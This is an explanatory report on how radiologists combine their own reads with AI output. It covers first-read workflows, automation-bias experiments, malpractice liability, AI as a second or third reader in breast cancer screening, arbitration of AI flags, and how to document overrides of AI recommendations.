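When the radiologists saw the AI's category first, they followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they answered first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The difference is only four readings. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit of about ten percentage points, but there is no sign that a first read provides strong protection.

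The comparison may even make the first read look better than it is. The radiologists would probably have made some of the 65 errors without AI, while the 61 include only changes from right to wrong. If some first answers were already wrong, the radiologists abandoned more than 33.9% of their correct ones.

Nobody has tested why the veterinary radiologists kept their answers and the breast radiologists did not. It may be easier to move one step along a scale than to reverse a yes-or-no answer, even though a single BI-RADS step can decide whether a woman has a biopsy. The veterinary radiologists also had 33 answers to reconsider on each X-ray, and those who answered first found the AI useful on only 17% of the images. Fogliato and colleagues summarise experiments with lay people, which also had mixed results. One found that answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice, another found that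 it slightly improved accuracy, and a third found that the order made no difference.

The mammography experiment also tested heatmaps, which colour the areas of the image that most influenced the AI. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed the AI's wrong category in 17.8% of readings when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct answer in 17.2% when they read the mammogram first. Both rates were roughly half those without heatmaps, a far larger difference than changing the order made. However, the heatmap session came last, when the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice. AuntMinnieEurope reports that a safer workflow may require a documented unaided read, but the results on order do little to support this.

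The order may matter in another way when the AI is a language model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) asked 70 American doctors to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their answers. The other 43 answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

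The doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they saw its analysis after answering and 85% when they saw it before. Chance could easily explain the three-point gap between the two AI groups (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it after answering (1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis, and the researchers planted no errors in its output. The trial is therefore better evidence of how much a first read lowers scores when the advice is good than of how well it protects doctors from bad advice.

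These doctors were willing to revise their first answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The AI gave reasons and criticised each proposed diagnosis, which may have made its advice easier to use than the flags on the dog X-rays.

Everett and colleagues also found signs that the AI was anchoring on the doctors' answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model sometimes followed them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% when the AI had gone first. The 3% is surprisingly low, given that those doctors had seen the AI's list before writing their own, so the size of the gap is doubtful. A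 doctor who shares her answer with the AI may take its agreement as independent confirmation when it partly reflects what she told it. A hospital can easily avoid this by running the AI on the case alone.

### Rejecting good advice after committing to an answer

Suppose the radiologist has locked "no bleed" when a correct flag appears over the bright band. She looks again, but she may be looking for reasons to call the band thickened membrane. Fogliato and colleagues cite several findings from psychology that could explain this. People dislike contradicting themselves, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe and find it hard to give up a decision they have put effort into. They also tend to regret reversing a decision, even if the reversal improved the result. A radiologist who has mentally finished a scan also has to interrupt the next task to reopen it.

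Whether a first read helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases. If a first read leads professionals to correct 20 percentage points more of those errors, they get 10 more cases right. But if it also leads them to reject correct advice in one more of every hundred cases where the AI is right, they get 9.5 more of the other 950 wrong, which leaves a net gain of only half a case.

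More generally, a first read reduces the number of errors only if

e × (extra share of AI errors corrected) > (1 − e) × (extra share of correct advice rejected)

where e is the AI's error rate. At an error rate of 5%, the extra share of AI errors corrected has to be more than 19 times the extra share of correct advice rejected. At 20%, it has to be more than four times.

| Net change per 1,000 cases (illustration) | AI wrong on 50 | AI wrong on 200 |
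|---|---|---|
| 20 points more AI errors corrected, 1 point more correct advice rejected | 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 saved | 40 − 8 = 32 saved |
| 4 points more AI errors corrected, 2 points more correct advice rejected | 2 − 19 = 17 lost | 8 − 16 = 8 lost |

The bottom row uses the gaps that Fogliato and colleagues reported for the findings where they expected the least disagreement. Those gaps are too uncertain to predict what would happen in a hospital, but they show how a first read could make a good AI less useful. The table also gives every mistake equal weight, although a department might accept several extra false alarms to avoid one missed bleed.

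A first read therefore makes most sense when the software is often wrong, or when nobody knows its error rate on local patients. It is harder to justify when good local data show that the software rarely makes mistakes and that professionals who disagree with it are usually wrong.

A department can make it easier for professionals to change their minds. A radiologist who has recorded "no bleed, 60% sure" may find it easier to move to 40% than to retract a flat "no". The system could also show her how often the software was right in past disagreements of the same kind. If she still disagrees, a colleague who has not committed to either answer could decide. This is a stronger safeguard than vRad's, where the original radiologist makes the final decision.

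### Token first reads and reading time

A radiologist with forty scans in the queue can enter "no bleed" after two seconds, reveal the AI output and do her real reading with it on the screen. The department then has a time-stamped record of an independent judgment she never made. This is worse than having no first read, because managers and courts may believe the record.

Prefilled forms make token reads easier. In the veterinary experiment, every answer started at "no" and every likelihood at 0%, and about three-quarters of the likelihoods stayed at 0%. The researchers could not tell whether the radiologists were certain or had just left the default. A form should start blank so that the radiologist has to choose an answer.

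Even supervised volunteers do not always follow the steps. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a member of the research team demonstrated the procedure and stayed available throughout. Six of the 43 doctors who were meant to answer first still did not follow the instructions in every case. Some pasted in the case without their own answers. All 27 doctors who saw the AI output first followed their simpler procedure. The six may still have thought through the cases themselves, but shortcuts are likely to be more common in a busy hospital than in a paid one-hour session.

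A department can check its own data for token first reads. Suspicious signs include entries locked within a few seconds, particularly on scans with many images, and first answers that are much less accurate than the same radiologist's readings on days when the AI is off. A minimum viewing time is less useful, because a scan can sit open while the radiologist does something else. If radiologists don't have time to do a proper first read of every scan, doing one on a random tenth is better than collecting token answers for all of them.

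Answering before seeing the AI output may take only a little more time. Veterinary radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds per image whether or not they answered first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they saw the AI output first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six doctors who had not followed the instructions increased the difference to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant, but that comparison is less reliable because all six came from the same group.

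The added time depends mostly on how much the radiologist rereads. In the hypothetical department with 1,000 head scans, the radiologists and the software disagreed on 160. A two-minute second look at each of those 160 scans would add about 5.3 hours. A full three-minute reread of every scan would add 50 hours.

### How mock jurors see a first read

A first read may also protect the professional in court. Researchers have found that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein, Baird and three colleagues tested whether a first read reduces that risk. They had released an earlier version as *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

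The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The patient needed a brain scan before receiving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

Half the participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. The others learned that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result and found no bleed either time. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants were told to judge the radiologist by the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use.

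Of the 142 mock jurors who considered the single read, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who considered the double read. The difference is almost 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). According to Carey, 56.3% sided with the patient when no AI was involved. That figure must come from different participants, because both groups in this experiment read about AI. The comparison suggests that a first read removed most or all of the extra blame for rejecting a correct flag.

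Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the researchers did not investigate the jurors' reasons. Carey suggests that jurors penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, but the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Jurors may have valued a judgment that the AI could not have influenced. They may also have given the radiologist credit simply for looking twice. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice with the AI's flag visible both times, would have helped separate these explanations.

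The experiment measures perceived liability, not safety. In both versions, the radiologist makes the same mistake and the patient suffers the same injury. Nobody read a real scan, so the results cannot show whether a first read makes the mistake more or less likely. Bernstein and colleagues expect a first read to reduce automation bias, but Carey notes that they describe this as theoretical. A first read could even make radiologists less accurate, by making them too attached to their own answers, and still make jurors less likely to find them liable.

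In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability, which he thinks each practice has to weigh for itself. A hospital should also count any patients harmed because radiologists rejected good AI advice, since it would be hard to defend a workflow that helped the hospital win more lawsuits but led radiologists to miss more bleeds.

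Real trials also differ from the experiment. The mock jurors answered a question about a short written case, without hearing experts disagree about the scan or deliberating with other jurors. Penn State notes that most malpractice claims settle out of court, though a lawyer's guess about what a jury would do can affect the size of a settlement.

The first read would probably impress an English judge less. It would help the radiologist answer an allegation of poor oversight, because it is good evidence that she exercised her own judgment and then considered the flag. But her unqualified report would be no easier to defend under *Penney*, because her reason for it would still be weak, even though she had given it twice.

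### When the locked answer was right

The experiment tested the case where the record helps the radiologist most, because she reached the same answer before and after seeing the flag. The record could be much more awkward for her. Suppose she locks in a first read of "thin bleed along the tentorium, 70% sure", and the software finds nothing. She assumes the software is better than she is at detecting faint bands and changes her report to "no bleed", and the patient suffers brain damage.

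| First answer | Software | Final report | What the record means for a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed | Correct flag | No bleed | She formed her own view and then rejected good advice |
| Bleed | No flag | No bleed | She had the right answer and gave it up |
| No bleed | No flag | No bleed | She and the software missed the bleed separately |

Without the locked answer in the middle row, her expert could say that many competent radiologists would have missed such a thin bleed. With it, the patient's lawyer can reply that she saw the bleed. The lawyer can also use her entry to answer the questions from *Penney* about what the scan showed and whether a careful radiologist could have failed to see it. She is left to defend only her decision to change her answer, and the software's negative result is a weak reason for that if she knew little about how well it detects thin bleeds.

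The locked entry also helps the patient prove causation, which could make a difficult claim easy. The careful reading is already on file, so he only has to show what the ward would have done with it.

These are inferences from the ordinary rules of negligence. No court appears to have ruled on such a record, and none of the mock jurors in the *Nature Health* experiment considered one. A jury might sympathise with a doctor who took the AI output seriously as a second opinion, or it might fault her for abandoning a correct first read because of it.

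A time-stamped record of the radiologist's first read is more helpful when she and the software separately miss the same bleed. It would at least prove that she did not miss the bleed because the software had reassured her. But according to AJMC, nobody knows whether a double read reduces liability when the AI misses an abnormality.

If a hospital deleted first answers once the final report was ready, it would destroy evidence that helps radiologists who kept an independent view, along with data on how the software affects radiologists. Deleting an entry after a patient has complained could look like concealment. Some American states protect records made for quality review, but a first answer that forms part of a patient's diagnosis may not qualify, so radiologists should assume that the patient's lawyers will see it.

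Radiologists who know this may be reluctant to change a locked answer even when the software is right. Hospitals can reduce that reluctance by treating changes as routine and asking for the clinical reason at the time. If a radiologist dropped "thin bleed" because a scan from the previous year showed an identical band, a one-line note with the date of that scan would let her expert explain why the change was sensible.

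## Using AI as a second reader in breast cancer screening

A radiologist who reads first without AI must then weigh their own view fairly against the AI's. Breast screening programmes in much of Europe have long avoided the same problem between colleagues by having two people read each mammogram and using a set procedure to settle disagreements. AI can take over one of the roles in this system, and several large studies have tested the effects.

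### Double reading and arbitration

In the NHS programme, two trained readers each decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* covers 46 English centres, of which 13 sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 to a group of two or more. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, to keep recalls down.

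*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes a slightly different practice in the Netherlands. When two radiologists disagree, one of them looks again and either recalls the woman or brings in a third radiologist. In 2024, the Dutch programme recalled 20,002 women, 2.3% of those screened, and found 6,303 cancers, or about one for every three recalls. Each year, about 2,200 more cancers, called interval cancers, appear between screening rounds, within two years of a clear result. In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram and the recall rate is about 10%, partly because doctors worry about being sued over a missed cancer.

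A second human reader finds more cancers and causes more false alarms, according to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome*, a study of Dutch readers who could not see each other's decisions. In the NHS, the second reader can often see the first reader's decision. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied mammograms from 125,000 women at five NHS services, and only one service hid its readers' decisions from each other. The first reader's decision can't influence software that analyses only the images, so an AI second reader could be more independent than the human it replaces.

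### Four ways to use the AI

People use "second reader" loosely for several arrangements, which differ in whether the radiologist sees the AI's output before deciding.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | Does the human reader decide blind to the AI? | Who settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one reader | Reads each mammogram in place of a second person | Yes | Human arbitrators, who see the AI's marks |
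| AI is a third reader | Reads each mammogram as well as two people | Yes | Human panel, who see the AI's marks |
| AI sorts cases | Decides whether one or two people read the mammogram | Not in the main trial, where readers saw its marks | Humans |
| AI arbitrates | Decides on cases that human readers have disagreed about or recalled | Yes, since they decide before it does | The AI |

Blind reading protects the first opinion in three of these arrangements. In the first two, human arbitrators then decide how much weight to give the AI's reading, and the studies suggest that they give it little.

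### AI in place of one reader

In *AI as an independent second reader*, Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025) ran the commercial software Transpara on 42,236 Dutch mammograms from 2016 to 2018. They knew which women had developed cancer in the following four years. The radiologists had read the mammograms years earlier, so the AI could not have influenced them. The researchers then simulated a programme in which the first radiologist and the AI were the only two readers.

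Recalls rose from 1,244 with two radiologists to 2,112 with one radiologist and the AI. Whether the 868 extra recalls are worthwhile depends on which cancers count as found. The 580 mammograms from women with cancer covered 291 cancers that the programme detected at the time, 102 interval cancers and 187 that emerged later.

| Cancers that count as found | Two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI | Extra cancers | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
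|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those detected at the time | 291 | 282 | −9 | No gain |
| Those plus interval cancers | 291 | 311 | 20 | 43 |
| All cancers within four years | 291 | 349 | 58 | 15 |
| All, with double reading credited for later cancers too | about 300 | 349 | about 49 | 18 |

The top row is biased against the AI because nobody in 2017 acted on cancers that only the AI flagged, so the programme could not have detected them then. The bottom row is the fairest comparison. *AI Strengthens Population Breast Screening*, a trade article, gives the sensitivity of double reading as 51.7%, or about 300 of the 580 cancers. The additional nine were presumably in women whom the radiologists recalled but whose cancers the hospital did not find until later.

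Even 18 recalls per extra cancer may be optimistic, because it assumes that hospital tests would have found a cancer months or years before it was otherwise diagnosed. The AI may also have flagged the right woman but the wrong part of her breast. In the NHS study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) found that Google's software flagged 27% of interval cancers but marked the right place in only 16%. If half the later cancers in the Dutch data are excluded for this reason, in both arrangements, the gain shrinks to about 20 cancers and the number of recalls per extra cancer rises to 43.

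Of the later cancers that the AI flagged, 93% were invasive at diagnosis, compared with 67% of those the radiologists had found. They were also more often larger than 20 millimetres, though the size comparison exaggerates the difference because these tumours had up to four more years to grow.

The Dutch simulation did not include arbitration of the AI's flags, which van Winkel and colleagues say a real programme would need. Warren and colleagues tested arbitration using two versions of the readings for 45,602 women at two London centres. One version kept the original decisions of both human readers, and the other replaced the second reader's decision with the software's. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under their own centre's rules.

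Before arbitration, one reader plus AI flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, and two human readers flagged 15.4%. For cancers found at the next screening round, the figures were 34.0% and 12.8%. Arbitration removed most of this advantage. Afterwards, one reader plus AI recalled 8.8% of the interval cancers, compared with 5.9% for two human readers, and 8.1% of the next-round cancers, compared with 5.5%.

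After arbitration, overall sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. Sensitivity was low because the study counted cancers that emerged up to 39 months after the mammogram. The study set out to show that using AI as the second reader was no worse than using two humans, and it did. AI also nearly halved initial human readings, but it more than doubled arbitrations, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time still falls by 36% at that centre and 44% at the other.

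In 93 cases, the AI correctly recalled a woman with cancer and the arbitrators overruled it, but its marks had not always shown them where the cancer was. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24, the cancer and at least one harmless area in 20, one of several cancers in four, and the wrong place in 36.

The arbitrators rejected 2,400 of the AI's recalls, and in 2,307 of those cases (96%) they were right because the woman was healthy. A panel that stopped rejecting the AI's recalls would find more cancers early, but it would also recall thousands of healthy women.

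*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of AI in a working screening programme. Two radiologists and the Lunit software each read mammograms from 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. The radiologists could not see each other's decisions or the AI's. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a case, two radiologists with access to all the information discussed it to reach a consensus. This design let the researchers calculate what different combinations of readers would have found.

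| Readers | Cases for consensus | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist plus AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists plus AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

With AI in place of one radiologist, the programme would have found 11 more cancers with 73 fewer recalls, a much better result than in the Dutch simulation. The most likely reason is that the consensus discussion removed false alarms that the simulation counted as recalls. However, the trial counted only cancers found within three months, so it did not measure how many cancers the panels wrongly dismissed.

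The second row is also a calculation, because the panels always had both radiologists' opinions. In a real two-reader programme, a panel that sees an AI flag will know that only one radiologist has cleared the woman, and may recall her more readily.

Which human reader AI replaces can also matter. RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* describes a simulation with more than 249,000 Danish mammograms. Replacing the first reader with AI maintained cancer detection, while replacing the second reduced sensitivity by 1.5 percentage points. Workload fell by about 49% in both cases.

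### AI as a third reader

A programme that can keep both human readers can add the AI as a third. The radiologists still read blind, and each still has a human colleague as backup. In ScreenTrustCAD, adding the third reader led to 19 more cancers detected and 87 more recalls, or fewer than five extra recalls for each extra cancer.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, found a smaller benefit in Germany. They added the AI software Transpara to double reading for 15,356 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's score, and the highest-risk cases went to a consensus meeting where the score was visible. Double reading found 105 cancers, and adding the AI found ten more. Recalls rose from 689 to 838, or about 15 more recalls for each extra cancer found, and the number of cases sent to the consensus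 meeting rose by 61%.

Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, all of a relatively slow-growing type. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive. The numbers are small, but they are a good reason to keep a second human reader where staffing allows.

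Among 10,889 women in Aberdeen, the GEMINI study found 11 cancers with AI support in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* also reports that a software fault prevented the AI from receiving the images of 4,992 women. The AI's exclusion criteria ruled out another 1,260 examinations. Women whose images never reach the AI still get two human readings if the AI is a third reader, but if it has replaced the second reader, someone has to notice the missing reading and arrange another.

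### AI that sorts the cases

MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women, is the strongest evidence that AI can improve breast screening, but it tested a different arrangement from using AI as a second reader. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the AI software Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the software's output while they read. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

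An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*Augmentation or erosion?*). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports clearer later results of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false positives. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, which are those that appear between screening rounds. That difference could be due to chance, but it is reassuring because interval cancers would not fall if the extra cancers found by screening were all harmless.

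None of this shows how well an independent AI second reader works. Only one radiologist read each mammogram with a low score, and that radiologist could see that the software had rated it low risk. Two radiologists read each mammogram with a score of 10, but both saw the same AI marks, so a misleading mark could affect both. Lehnen and colleagues describe the visible output as a deliberate attempt to create a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists search harder when the score is high and recall fewer women when it is low. MASAI cannot separate the effect of this bias from the effect of the sorting.

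The bias can also be harmful. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They flagged 59% without AI and 46% when they could see its output, closer to the AI's own rate of 36%. Their specificity rose from 67% to 85%, but their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%.

MASAI is good evidence for a hospital that wants to use Transpara as the trial did, but one that wants two separate opinions should rely mainly on ScreenTrustCAD and on Warren and colleagues.

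### AI that arbitrates

There is much less evidence on letting the AI make the final decision after humans have read the mammogram. The closest study is *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, which examined 2,257 past examinations of women who had been recalled by two readers and an arbiter. The AI scored each suspicious area, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if it had been able to cancel recalls.

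At the lowest cutoff, it would have spared about 600 women an unnecessary recall, but it would also have reduced sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1% by dismissing about 17 malignant areas that humans had correctly recalled. The readers formed their opinions independently of the AI, but that would not have helped the patients in those 17 cases. This arrangement makes more sense if the AI can only advise the arbitrators, or if it can add recalls but not cancel them.

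### How the two opinions lose their independence

Human arbitrators usually know which opinion came from the AI. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI's boxes appeared on the images and the human reader's comments were on paper, so the researchers could not hide the difference. The arbitrators looked at the current and previous mammograms before seeing either opinion, so they could form their own first. But only one had earlier experience of AI. Of the 21 who completed a survey, 12 thought the AI flagged too many calcium deposits, and 12 thought it was unreliable when earlier mammograms were available, since it did not analyse them.

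*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower et al., *Radiology*, 2025) examines what the trial's panels did with each kind of flag. The first four columns below come from the paper, and the last is derived from them.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flags | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 5 |
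| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 283 |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet 22% of the women recalled because of the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled because of one radiologist. This gap is partly because panels recalled only the women with the most convincing AI flags. The last column avoids this problem by counting every flag, and it shows that cancer was still found twice as often after a flag from the AI alone as after a flag from one radiologist.

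Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two fellow radiologists had seen nothing "nudged" the panels towards dismissing an AI flag. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they also allow that the AI may flag signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,800 women whose AI-only flags the panels dismissed had cancer.

A programme could present both opinions in the same format, for example as plain outlines without a name, so that arbitrators judge the image and not the source. But this would hide useful information. An arbitrator who knows that the software cannot compare the image with last year's mammogram has a good reason to discount its flag on an unchanged scar. It may be better to keep the source visible and show panels how often each kind of flag has turned out to be cancer. The ScreenTrustCAD panels did not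 have the table above while they were working, and having it might have led them to look longer at the AI's flags.

Arbitrators also get used to dismissing flags. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrated cases came from healthy women. A reader who has dismissed a dozen false alarms in a row may give the next flag less attention.

The first reader's independence is also at risk, even if she never sees the AI's output on the case she is reading. She may search less carefully because she expects the AI, reading after her, to catch what she misses. She also learns what it tends to flag. Lehnen and colleagues note that their radiologists saw the software's results at consensus meetings, which may have influenced their later readings. If she comes to overlook the same cancers as the software, more of them will get past both readers.

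The studies so far provide very little evidence on whether first readers keep their independent judgment when AI replaces the second reader. The first readers in the Dutch and London data read the images years before AI was added, and those in Stockholm and Germany still had a human colleague reading the same images. A programme that removes that colleague should compare each reader's recall and detection rates before and after the change, and check a random sample of each reader's readings against a second person's.

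### National programmes and the EDITH trial

Most European programmes still have two radiologists read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. The Netherlands was not yet using AI in screening in August 2025, according to Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists*. Ritse Mann, who led the Dutch study, blamed the national computer systems, which were not ready and needed funding. He said that Sweden, which organises screening by region, was already using AI.

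Mann described the Swedish approach as replacing the second radiologist with AI and bringing in a second person only when the AI is uncertain. This is closer to MASAI's sorting than to a separate second reader. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, uses similar language in *AI can act as your second reader for breast cancer screening programmes*, claiming that over 60% of breast screening in Denmark and roughly 25% in Sweden uses its product as a second reader. The vendor's figures don't show whether radiologists see the AI's marks before they decide. A researcher on the Danish simulation told RSNA that Denmark's national guidelines forbid replacing human radiologists completely.

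In the UK, the pressure to adopt AI comes largely from a shortage of staff. Warren and colleagues report that the country has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and that the gap may reach 40% by 2028. The government has announced a trial of AI in breast screening called EDITH. In March 2026, Warren and colleagues still described it as upcoming. Their study used old mammograms and affected nobody's care, so a prospective trial is the natural next step. That trial would be especially useful if it measured how first readers behave when they know software will read after them.

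### Who answers for a correct flag that arbitrators dismissed

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman attends an NHS centre where AI has replaced the second reader. The first reader sees nothing suspicious. The software outlines a faint distortion, so two arbitrators look at it, decide it has not changed since her last mammogram and clear her. Fourteen months later she finds a lump in the same place that turns out to be cancer.

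Under ordinary negligence rules, the first reader is in a fairly strong position. She never saw the flag, so nobody can accuse her of ignoring it. Following *Penney*, a court would ask whether a reader using reasonable care could have missed the distortion.

Even if the first reader was careless, her mistake may not have caused the harm, because the AI's flag sent the case to arbitration anyway. That depends on which cases the centre arbitrates. If it arbitrates only disagreements, the patient would have been called straight back for tests if the reader had also chosen recall, so the mistake changed the outcome. If it arbitrates every recall, the patient has to show that the arbitrators would probably have recalled her if the reader had also been suspicious. Panels in Stockholm recalled 38.6% of women when a radiologist agreed with the AI and 4.6% when none did. Most of those women were healthy,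 so the figures can't show what would have happened to a woman with a visible cancer, but they suggest that a colleague's agreement can change the decision.

The claim is more likely to succeed against the arbitrators, who saw the distortion, knew that the software had marked it and made the final decision. Deciding together does not protect them, since each owes the patient reasonable care. Their best defence is the earlier mammogram, because radiologists generally worry less about a finding that has stayed the same for years, and this software could not make that comparison. If the distortion had grown and they missed the change, this defence would fail.

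The arbitrators could also point out that panels are right in 96% of cases where they overrule the AI. That would show that dismissing flags is normal and usually sensible, but under *Penney* it would not excuse a careless dismissal. The patient's lawyers would also rely on that court's view that a missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm. This argument has limits too, because arbitration exists to clear doubtful cases and would serve no purpose if arbitrators had to recall every woman about whom they felt any doubt.

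The position of the AI's mark also matters. If the software had outlined a harmless area in the other breast, the arbitrators would have been right to reject the mark. The flag would prove only that the AI recalled the correct woman, perhaps by luck, and the patient would have to show that the arbitrators should have found the cancer themselves.

The patient would normally sue the NHS trust that employs the reader at fault. A programme-level protocol only partly protects the individual reader. It is good evidence that using AI as the second reader was acceptable practice, so she should not have to defend the absence of a second human. If the protocol told her to read blind, it also supports her decision to do so. But it can't show that she read this mammogram carefully. And if it required arbitrators to check earlier images and they didn't, it would be evidence against them.

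A protocol also shifts some of the argument about negligence to the people who wrote it. The trust has to choose software authorised for the role, set its threshold and provide enough arbitrators. A trust that let arbitrations double without adding staff would struggle to blame a tired panel for a hasty decision. The trust should also know whether the AI works on images from its own mammography machines. About 16% of NHS machines are made by Siemens, but Siemens images made up only 0.9% of the training data for Google's software. In the London study, sensitivity on Siemens images was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI than with two human readers. That result rests on only 35 women with cancer and could be chance, but a trust with Siemens machines would be unwise to ignore it.

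Some protocols could remove the arbitrators' dilemma. Warren and colleagues mention sending women straight to recall when the AI is very confident. Arbitrators could not then dismiss those flags, and complaints about unnecessary recalls would concern the threshold the trust had chosen. If the AI could instead cancel recalls, it might send home a woman whom a radiologist had correctly recalled. The radiologist's record would clear her of blame, and the trust would have to explain why it let software overrule a radiologist without another person reviewing the case.

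## Recording the reasons for overriding AI

The radiologist who mistook a bleed for thickened membrane and the arbitrators who cleared the woman with the faint distortion both overrode the software, and nobody recorded why in either case.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, asks hospitals in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* to keep clear audit trails, including any reasons for following or overriding AI recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises clinicians to make sure they can justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on some ground other than that the system produced it, and to record that justification.

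### What a useful record contains

A useful override record has five parts:

- The AI output and the software version.
- The professional's own finding, described so that someone else can look for it on the image.
- The reason for disagreeing in this patient's case.
- The tool's known error rate for this kind of finding, preferably from local data.
- The follow-up: what should happen next, and who knows about it.

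The system can fill in the first and fourth parts automatically. For a chatbot, Clyde & Co would also record why the clinician chose the tool and what prompt she gave it.

Suppose the 70-year-old man on a blood thinner had also had a head scan the year before. A poor entry for the new scan might read:

> AI flag noted. Not felt to be significant. Clinical judgment.

A good one might read:

> 23:14. Software v4.2 flagged possible blood along the left tentorium. I see a thin, smooth band there. The same band is on the CT of 12 March last year, so it is probably thickened membrane. In our local audit, the software was right in 15 of 50 disagreements about bands at this site. The patient is on a blood thinner and I can't exclude a thin bleed. I advised holding the next dose and repeating the CT at 05:00. I told the ward doctor by phone at 23:20.

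The first entry could apply to any scan. It records that the radiologist disagreed, which is already clear from her report, but gives no reason anyone could check. An expert can check the second entry by opening last year's scan and seeing whether the band is there.

The error rate in the good entry could help or hurt her. The software was wrong in most such disagreements but right in three out of ten. If she had recorded that figure and sent the man home without a repeat scan, the entry would look like an admission that she had accepted a substantial risk of a bleed. The earlier scan lowers the risk, though nobody can say exactly how much. Her follow-up addresses the remaining doubt and is the part of the entry most likely to protect the patient.

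### Which decisions need a reason

The most important design choice is which decisions need a reason. Many systems would naturally ask for one only when the clinician overrides the AI. Disagreeing then takes a minute of typing, compared with a click to agree. This gives a radiologist who is only slightly more confident in her own answer an incentive, unrelated to the scan, to accept the software's. The hospital also learns nothing about the cases where she accepted a wrong answer.

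NHS Resolution refers to reasons for following AI recommendations as well as for overriding them, and Clyde & Co advises clinicians to record why they agreed with the AI. Neither explains how a busy department could do this for every scan.

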